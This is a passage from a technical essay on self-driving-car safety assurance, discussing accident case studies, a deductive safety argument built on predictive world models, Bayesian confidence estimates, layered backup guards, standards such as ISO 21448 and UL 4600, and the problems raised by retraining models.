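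By this account, the cars recognised that the lights were out and had a suitable rule for it, but the fallback failed because it relied on remote staff who could help only a few cars at a time. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and a power cut raises requests from 10 a minute to 90. The queue then grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait ten minutes. Tests with one confused car at a time would not reveal this delay, because it arises when many cars meet the same surprise at once.

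The power cut complicates Koopman's recommendation of remote approval for the Cruise car. Requiring approval is sensible when someone may be underneath the car, and such cases should be rare enough for staff to respond quickly. But a car that needs approval at every doubtful traffic light may block a junction that a fire engine has to cross. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In the terms of the 2020 proposal, this information is Level 2 knowledge that explains many surprises at once.

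### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the cases by the main failure in updating or response and lists the information that could have led to a better action.

| Case | Main failure | Useful information already available |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | No surprise in the autopilot | Loran-C position, the receiver's "invalid" mark |
| Uber, Tempe | Surprise without memory | The pedestrian's earlier positions |
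| Cruise, San Francisco | Surprise put down to the wrong cause, followed by an unsafe response | The lost track, the camera's view of her legs |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Not clear: no surprise, or surprise without memory | The pickup's movement from frame to frame |
| Waymo, power cut | Unsafe response | The same failure at many junctions |

How to classify the Phoenix case depends on facts that Waymo has not published. If every error stayed within the expected noise, the system was wrong but had no surprise to detect. If the errors were large and the software corrected the position each time without checking its motion model, the failure was the same kind as in Tempe.

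More sensitive detection would not have been enough in Tempe or after the Cruise impact. The Uber software repeatedly changed how it classified the woman, and another alarm would have helped only if it had led the car to slow down or keep her tracking history. In the Cruise car, the detector did its narrow task, but the diagnosis failed.

Useful signals are easier to pick out in hindsight. A pedestrian was standing in the next lane before the Cruise collision, but that happens many times a day without anyone being hit. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an impact, while Exponent found that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Designers can settle that dispute only by counting how often a proposed warning would also sound in ordinary traffic, as in section 5 for robot alarms.

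### What these cases cannot show about frequency

These five cases were chosen because they are instructive and well documented, so they cannot show how common each failure is. Investigators write reports about deaths and groundings, but not about the times a car meets something unexpected, revises its model correctly and drives on. Errors without surprise are especially hard to count. If the Royal Majesty had drifted the same distance over deep water, its officers might have found the loose cable in port and filed no report.

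Even when the mileage is known, the rate of such rare events can be estimated only roughly. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. One event in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one in about 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million.

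Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulation that its collision detector could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled units drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have such a crash about once every three and a half months at the higher rate and about once every three years at the lower one. The estimate depends on whether the simulations contained the right situations, and this crash involved a situation that the software's designers had not handled.

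First accounts of an accident may also be wrong. About three hours after the collision, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel's investigation found that the staff did not yet know the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Anyone who classified the accident from that draft would have recorded a late but successful emergency stop.

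## Can the parts be joined into a sound safety argument?

The parts can be joined into an argument whose conclusion would follow from its premises, but engineers cannot yet support all of those premises for a self-driving car. Jha and colleagues sketch the argument in about a page and expect that it can be made deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the supporting claims are true. Anyone who doubts the conclusion then has to find a false or missing premise.

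### The claims and what they rest on

The main claim is that the car is safe within its ODD. This rests on two other claims, that the car's actions are safe according to the model and that the model is safely approximate. The first row of the table covers the actions, and the other rows cover the model.

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is safe according to the model | The monitor's software is correct | Conventional verification |
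| When prediction errors are small, the model is safely approximate | There is no systemic misperception | Comparison with simulated worlds |
| It stays so after a hardware fault | The fault-tolerant computer platform handles the fault | Left to the platform's designers |
| It stays so after a local perception fault | The world changes smoothly for a few frames, or different kinds of sensor fail independently | None, though Jha and colleagues call independence plausible |
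| It stays so after a genuine surprise | Level 2 repairs the model or acts in the world, and its additions only make the model more cautious | Left to each system's designers |

The last three rows also require large errors to occur whenever something is wrong, which Jha and colleagues propose to test by fault injection.

The argument lacks a premise that the model is safely approximate to begin with. The rows about the model explain only how it stays that way from one frame to the next. In their 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues build the first model with the bottom-up perception that they otherwise distrust, and they use it again when the model has to be rebuilt from scratch. A parked car can take a minute to check its first model, but a car that rebuilds its model at 30 m/s travels 15 m in five frames and has no trusted predictions to check the result against. It could start by treating everywhere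 it has not yet seen as occupied, but then it might find no safe plan.

### What small errors prove

For a measured quantity such as a distance, the claim about small errors has a simple justification:

|model − world| ≤ |model − reading| + |reading − world|

The prediction error measures the first term on the right. Evidence against systemic misperception must bound the second. If the model is within 1 m of the reading and the reading is within 0.5 m of the truth, the model is wrong by at most 1.5 m. A monitor that enlarges every object by 1.5 m on all sides allows for this worst case. With this margin, small errors limit the possible harm as well as the average mismatch.

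This works only if both limits hold for every object in every frame, but simulation tests show at best that violations are rare. The margin also does not protect against objects missing from the model. Because the monitor looks several seconds ahead, it must also allow for errors in speed. An error of 1 m/s in the closing speed adds 3 m of error to the predicted gap after three seconds. Including this would increase the margin to 4.5 m, which is wider than most traffic lanes.

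Without a margin, the size of an error is a poor measure of the danger. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plans are feasible or which of them is safest. Suppose a car needs a gap of 2.9 m to pass between a parked van and an oncoming lorry. If the model shows 3.0 m and the real gap is 2.8 m, an error of 20 cm makes an unsafe plan look safe. An error of 2 m in the position of a car 200 m away may not change any such relation. Wang and colleagues cite research on learned models in which better one-step predictions did not reliably lead to better control.

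Planning makes this worse, because a planner searches for plans that look good and can find one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Suppose one candidate plan in a thousand is unsafe but looks safe in the model. If the planner compares 1,000 candidates and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate is such a plan is 63%. That plan may also look like the fastest, because the obstacle that should rule it out is missing from the model. With only 20 candidates, the chance falls to 2%. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting the planner to a few manoeuvres, but these may not include the best response to an emergency.

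### Is the list of causes complete?

The argument divides large errors into hardware faults, local perception faults and genuine surprises. A problem with the car's movement fits none of these neatly. Suppose the car brakes on a wet road and its model predicts that it will slow at 6 metres per second squared, but it slows at only 3. After one second it is 1.5 m further forward than predicted, so every sensor shows the objects ahead closer than predicted. Under the rule that the world has changed when many sensors disagree with the predictions, the car would revise the positions or speeds of the other vehicles when it should revise its estimate of its own braking. Wang and colleagues list other causes of such a mismatch, including outdated observations and commands that the system did not carry out as planned. They also describe attacks in which a false estimate still passes the test on prediction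 errors.

Two causes can also occur together. The system responds to a local fault by holding or extrapolating the affected values for a few frames, which is safe only if nothing unexpected happens in that time. Suppose a camera drops out for half a second once an hour, and sudden events that only the camera can detect happen ten times an hour. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 720 hours for one car, but more than once an hour across 1,000 cars on the road.

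Defining "genuine surprise" as any large error that the other two cases don't explain would make the list complete. The response to such an error would then have to be safe whatever its cause. Jha and colleagues leave that response to the designers of each system, so this definition moves the difficulty to the least developed part of the argument.

### Does Level 2 only make the model safer?

Part of this claim can be proved. Let S(M) be the set of plans that are safe in the model and S(W) the set that are safe in the world. A model is safely approximate when S(M) lies entirely within S(W). Suppose Level 2 adds a ghost, such as a possible car behind a lorry, and call the new model M′. Any plan that avoids everything in M′ also avoids everything in M, so

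S(M′) ⊆ S(M) ⊆ S(W)

The new model is therefore safely approximate too, even if Level 2's reason for adding the ghost was wrong.

The proof does not cover removals, which make more plans look safe. Level 2's removal of the painted bicycle in section 6 is an example.

Greater uncertainty can also make a model less cautious, although Jha and colleagues say in the 2022 talk that Level 2 typically increases uncertainty, which makes the model "more approximate, therefore safer". Suppose a monitor blocks any square of the occupancy grid that has at least a 10% chance of being occupied. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of four squares, each has a 25% chance, and the monitor blocks all four. If Level 2 then spreads that probability evenly over 16 squares, each has a chance of about 6%, and the monitor blocks none of them, even though the pedestrian is still in one of them.

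A monitor can avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities along the car's path. A plan that crosses four of the 16 squares then has a 25% chance of hitting her. More generally, designers could let Level 2 add possibilities freely but require sensor evidence before it removes any. Conventional software could enforce that rule, and the claim would then be true by the proof above. The car could still have no plan that looks safe, and the extra caution may then cause harm.

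### Putting a number on confidence

A deductive argument can be no more certain than its premises. The chance that at least one of several claims is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If the table's five claims are each 99% certain, that chance is at most 5%. If they are each 95% certain, it could be as high as 25%. A simulation test that reports 95% confidence, even read generously, would leave 5% doubt in a single row, as much as the maximum for all five claims at 99%.

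In the 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues suggest using the whole argument as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method developed by Lorenzo Strigini and others. Engineers begin with a probability *θ* that the system contains no dangerous faults. They make no assumption about how often it would fail if it did contain some, and use whichever failure rate *λ* gives the worst prediction. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *m* hours without one is at least the smallest value, over all *λ*, of

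[θ + (1 − θ) e^(−λ(n + m))] / [θ + (1 − θ) e^(−λn)]

The worst case is an intermediate *λ*, because a system with a very high *λ* would probably have failed already, and one with a very low *λ* would probably survive the next *m* hours as well. For a *θ* of 95% and an *m* of ten times *n*, the worst case is about one failure in 4*n* hours, and the chance of no failure in the next *m* hours is still at least 96%.

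This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that, with 95% prior confidence, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. So 10,000 hours of testing, which 100 cars running day and night could complete in about four days, would support 100,000 hours of use. If those hours also pass without failure, they support the next million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping and use it to explain how aircraft can enter service without the 115,000 years of testing mentioned in section 1.

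The result depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Minimum chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | No guarantee |

Testing adds little in the first row, since a system with a 95% chance of having no dangerous faults already has at least a 95% chance of never failing. Most of the confidence comes from the safety argument, so the calculation is useful only if that argument is good.

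Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not be eligible for CBI, because the traditional methods that justify a strong prior do not apply to them. An object detector that makes mistakes every day contains faults. A defender of the method could reply that the prior concerns the whole car, and that a detector's mistake is not dangerous if another sensor or the monitor always catches it. The prior also does not have to assume perfection. If engineers are 95% confident that the car has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure still give at least an 87% chance of having none in the next 100,000. So the method can be applied in principle, but somebody has to justify the 95%, and the missing premise and the gaps in the list of causes both make that harder.

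### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a seemingly convincing argument might fail. The car with less braking power than expected and the pedestrian spread over 16 squares are both examples. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong assurance case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They also say that people should test the case by arguing against it. Jha and colleagues list the search for defeaters among the remaining work.

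Accidents are a good source of defeaters. The Royal Majesty's autopilot relied on the claim that two position estimates would not be wrong at the same time. A reviewer could have defeated that claim before the ship sailed by asking whether both estimates could ever depend on the same compass.

Engineers can respond to a defeater with evidence that it does not apply, a change to the design, or a narrower claim. For the braking problem, they could compare the deceleration the car commands with the deceleration its motion sensors measure, and treat a mismatch as a separate kind of fault. They could also exclude icy roads from the ODD, provided the car can recognise ice in time.

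It is hard to know when to stop searching for defeaters, but having two teams search separately gives an estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so if the teams are independent, its 15 are probably about half of all the defeaters, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because a defeater that is hard for one team to think of is probably hard for the other too.

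### From an assured model to layered guards

Rushby's position changed between 2020 and 2024. The original proposal made the model the focus of assurance. In their shorter 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection for the near term, with diverse and conventionally assured guards. They describe assured perception, perhaps based on predictive processing, as an important longer-term challenge.

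Their report describes eight architectures, and all the ones it counts as assured include a backup guard that uses no machine learning. Without one, even a model that combines several different perception systems is only "weakly assured". Predictive processing still has a role, but it now has to support the smaller claim that the backup rarely needs to intervene.

This smaller claim is much easier to test. Suppose the learned layers must let dangerous situations reach the backup less than once per 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without one would be enough for 95% confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A car with a rate ten times lower would have about one in 40 million hours, at an average of 25 mph. To meet that rate, the backup could fail in up to one in 40,000 of the situations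 that reach it, which about 120,000 successful trials would support. Both tests are feasible, unlike a direct test of the whole car.

The calculation has two weak points. It assumes that the trials resemble the situations that get past the learned layers, which are likely to be the hardest ones, and that every dangerous situation triggers the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. One solution they suggest is to change the task, for example to running a shuttle bus on its own track, which does not need sophisticated perception.

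Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. It requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, and it does not let the safety argument rely on components that nobody understands. The opposing trustworthiness perspective holds that engineers can assure learned components directly by specifying what each component must perceive, identifying the hazards, collecting training data that cover them, and then testing the trained component.

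The best argument for trusting learned components is that simple guards cannot do everything a car needs in a city. A radar with a few control laws cannot distinguish a pedestrian who is about to cross from one who is waiting for a bus. A company that wants to operate there must either base its safety argument partly on its learned perception or rely on a guard that acts late and misses many hazards.

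Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives, but they do not think trustworthy perception is yet an adequate basis for an assured world model. Training sets are so large that other AI systems often label them, so nobody can vouch for their quality. A car's object detector also has no precise specification to verify it against.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the failure rate engineers have to demonstrate. They can show by testing that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand, at least under the conditions tested, but not that a car has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think that testing combined with carefully chosen training data could give enough confidence for less critical uses.

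### What standards require

Current standards leave the choice of architecture open. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situations, such as a car that cannot detect red cars. It classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous situations is acceptably low.

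UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and measurements in service to check whether the case's claims still hold. Prediction errors could be one such measurement. If the safety case assumes one unexplained surprise per 1,000 hours and the fleet records one per 100, the company can tell that part of its argument is wrong before anyone has been hurt.

Developers who follow the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments have to argue that a system stays safe when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is more specific about what the car must do then. The car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk, such as slowing to a stop. In a driverless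 car nobody can take over, so the car's own fallback has to work every time.

None of these documents sets a threshold for surprise or specifies how a car should update its model. A developer could use Jha and colleagues' argument to meet some of the documents' requirements, but would have to supply the missing evidence.

### The evidence on learned world models

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey cites 163 works and distinguishes four levels of evidence: the model's predictions, the choice of plan, the system's behaviour, and operation over time. Many studies show a failure in the predictions or the plan, but fewer trace its effects on actions and later updates. None of the evaluation resources that the survey examined combined tests of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention, and the ability to undo a bad update. The survey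 is not exhaustive, so a combined test may exist elsewhere.

Results at one level do not establish claims at the next. For example, Wang and colleagues treat the experiment in which Domberg and Schildbach hit a quadcopter with a broomstick as evidence that prediction errors can reveal a disturbance, but it does not show that the system can identify the cause or recover. Wang and colleagues also state that small errors do not prove safety. This contradicts the second row of the table unless engineers have ruled out systemic misperception and allowed for decision-critical errors.

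Zou, who works on the assurance of autonomous systems at York, identifies a different weakness. Learned world models are good at predicting what usually happens, but they generally do not represent the assumptions, operating limits and causes that a safety argument depends on. Suppose the drivers in the training recordings slow down in fog and so have fewer serious crashes there. A model could learn to associate fog with safety. If a car relied on that association and did not slow down in fog, it would lose the protection that slower driving gave. Anyone making a safety argument needs to know what would happen if visibility fell and nothing else changed, which is a question about causes. Zou proposes representing such causes explicitly in what she calls structural causal world models.

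### When the model changes after the tests

Evidence about a model applies to the version engineers tested. If a system retrains itself during operation, much of that evidence becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues explain that a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of the latent state, and a new dynamics model the safety margins. Engineers also have to repeat the comparison with simulated worlds, and alarm thresholds based on the old model's errors may be wrong.

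Retraining also resets the count of failure-free hours. If a fleet drives 1,000 hours a day and receives a new model every week, each version drives only 7,000 hours. Under CBI, that record might support confidence in another 70,000, but the company replaces the version before it can drive them. The record of earlier versions may justify some confidence in the company's methods, but it is not a test of the new model.

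Safety interventions can corrupt the data used for retraining and make the next model more dangerous. Suppose a planner proposes to drive past a parked van at full speed, the monitor brakes instead, and a pedestrian who steps out is unharmed. If the log pairs the proposed action with the actual outcome, the next model is trained to predict that driving past at full speed is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the action a system proposed from the one it carried out.

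A possible answer is to assure the updating process. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each new version on a fixed set of scenarios, running it alongside the old one without giving it full control, and keeping the old version ready to restore. These steps make updates safer, but repeated testing can still let an unacceptable model through. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and developers try 20 of them with independent results, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Developers therefore have to count the failed candidates as well as the successful one, and reserve some scenarios for a final test.

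Such a process suits a company that releases a new model every few months better than a car that retrains itself within minutes of a surprise. According to Wang and colleagues, there is little direct evidence that continuously updated systems can renew their own safety case automatically. Studies that measure forgetting after updates mostly report how well the system still performs its task, but a robot can perform as well as before while losing a safety margin.

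Evidence for a conventional backup guard stays valid longer, because retraining the model does not change the guard's sensors or software. This is another advantage of the 2024 layered design. The guard's measured failure rate may still become outdated if the new model lets different or harder situations reach it.
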